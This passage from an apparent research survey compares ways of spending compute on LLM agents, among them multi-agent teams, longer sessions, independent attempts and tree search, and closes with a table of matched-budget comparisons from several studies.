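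In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. The agents' posts suggest that this copying spreads a good idea quickly but also draws the whole team towards one approach, whereas separate teams can settle on different ones.

On three tasks, teams in which one agent assigned all the work and the others could not see each other's results did worse than both separate agents and teams without a manager. Kim and colleagues found large gains from a coordinator on financial questions, but those questions split into separate parts, whereas in these three tasks every agent can work on the whole problem.

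On the graph task, Wang and colleagues also tested longer sessions. One agent averaged 52.0 points after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. For the same 12 agent-hours, the better of two separate 6-hour agents averaged 57.6 and a team of two averaged 57.4. A second attempt raised the score much more than a longer one did, and with two agents, communication between the agents did not raise it further. The 6-hour scores come from agents with a 12-hour deadline, and agents with a shorter deadline might have used their time differently.

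The advantage of teams depends on the model, and it is small when the model usually succeeds alone. With the stronger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, small teams led throughout on three of eight tasks and tied on three. Separate agents led by about a point on the mathematics task, and on the remaining task they led until both methods reached the maximum score.

The money can also be spent on a better model. One team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6-sol agents. When spending was equal to the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, the Qwen teams scored higher than GPT-5.6-sol on four of the eight tasks with enough runs to compare.

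The main weakness is the small number of team runs. Each task had only 10 or 11 runs with teams of ten, so the score for ten teams is close to the highest score from any of those runs. The result for 50 agents, where the small teams won on 11 of 12 tasks, is steadier because it averages over many possible sets of five teams. Teams of 100 had only one or two runs per task. In the largest teams, the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts, which may have made older findings harder to locate. All the results depend on a reliable scoring program, and choosing the best team without one would bring back the verification gap.

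### Which pairs have a matched test

Tree search has the least evidence at equal budgets. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) compares it with repeated sampling on mathematics problems. With 30,000 tokens per problem, Llama-3.1-8B produced about 1,710 correct answers to hard problems by repeated sampling and 711 by a standard form of tree search. These totals can include several correct answers to the same problem, so they don't show which method solved more problems. The problems also involve no environment, so the experiment doesn't test the main attraction of tree search for agents, which is that the agent sees where an action leads.

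The table lists each pair of axes. No experiment covers every axis with the same model and tasks, and none uses Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Pair | Task and model | Unit of cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More steps or longer thinking | 62 WebArena tasks, Gemma 3 12B | Tokens | 28% or more against about 26% (Shen and colleagues) |
| More steps or voting on actions | The same | Tokens | 28% or more against less than 27% (Shen and colleagues) |
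| Longer thinking or voting on actions | The same | Tokens | Similar small gains; voting used more tokens (Shen and colleagues) |
| More steps or independent attempts | BrowseComp-ZH, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Dollars | About 37% for $0.23 with checked answers, or for over $0.50 with a vote (Liu and colleagues) |
| More steps or independent attempts | Graph task, Qwen3.8-27B | Agent-hours | 52.7 for one long session, 57.6 for the better of two short ones (Wang and colleagues) |
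| More steps or a team | Graph task, Qwen3.8-27B | Agent-hours | 52.7 for one long session, 57.4 for a team of two (Wang and colleagues) |
| Independent attempts or teams | 12 scored tasks, Qwen3.8-27B | Agent-hours | Ten teams of ten beat 100 agents on 10 tasks (Wang and colleagues) |
| Independent answers or teams | MMLU-Pro, no environment, Llama 3.1 70B | Computing time | 68.7% for voting, 70.0% for debate, 71.4% for a mixture (Wunderlich and colleagues) |
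| Longer thinking or a team | Questions with several linked facts, no tools, four models | Thinking tokens | One agent ahead at 1,000 tokens, nearly level with most teams at 10,000 (Tran and Kiela) |
| Longer thinking or independent attempts | HotPotQA and GSM8K, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Tokens, measured but not equal | Revising one attempt was better value on mathematics; three attempts scored higher on HotPotQA (Simhadri) |
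| Learned choice of actions or independent attempts | WebShop, Llama-2-7B | Same inference budget | Average reward of 70.3 against 67.9 (*QLASS*) |
| Tree search or independent attempts | Mathematics only | Tokens | Apparently untested at equal cost with an environment |
| Tree search or more steps | None | None | Apparently untested once the pages visited during the search count as steps |
| Tree search or longer thinking | None | None | Apparently untested at equal cost with an environment |
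| Any action search or a team | None | None | Apparently untested |
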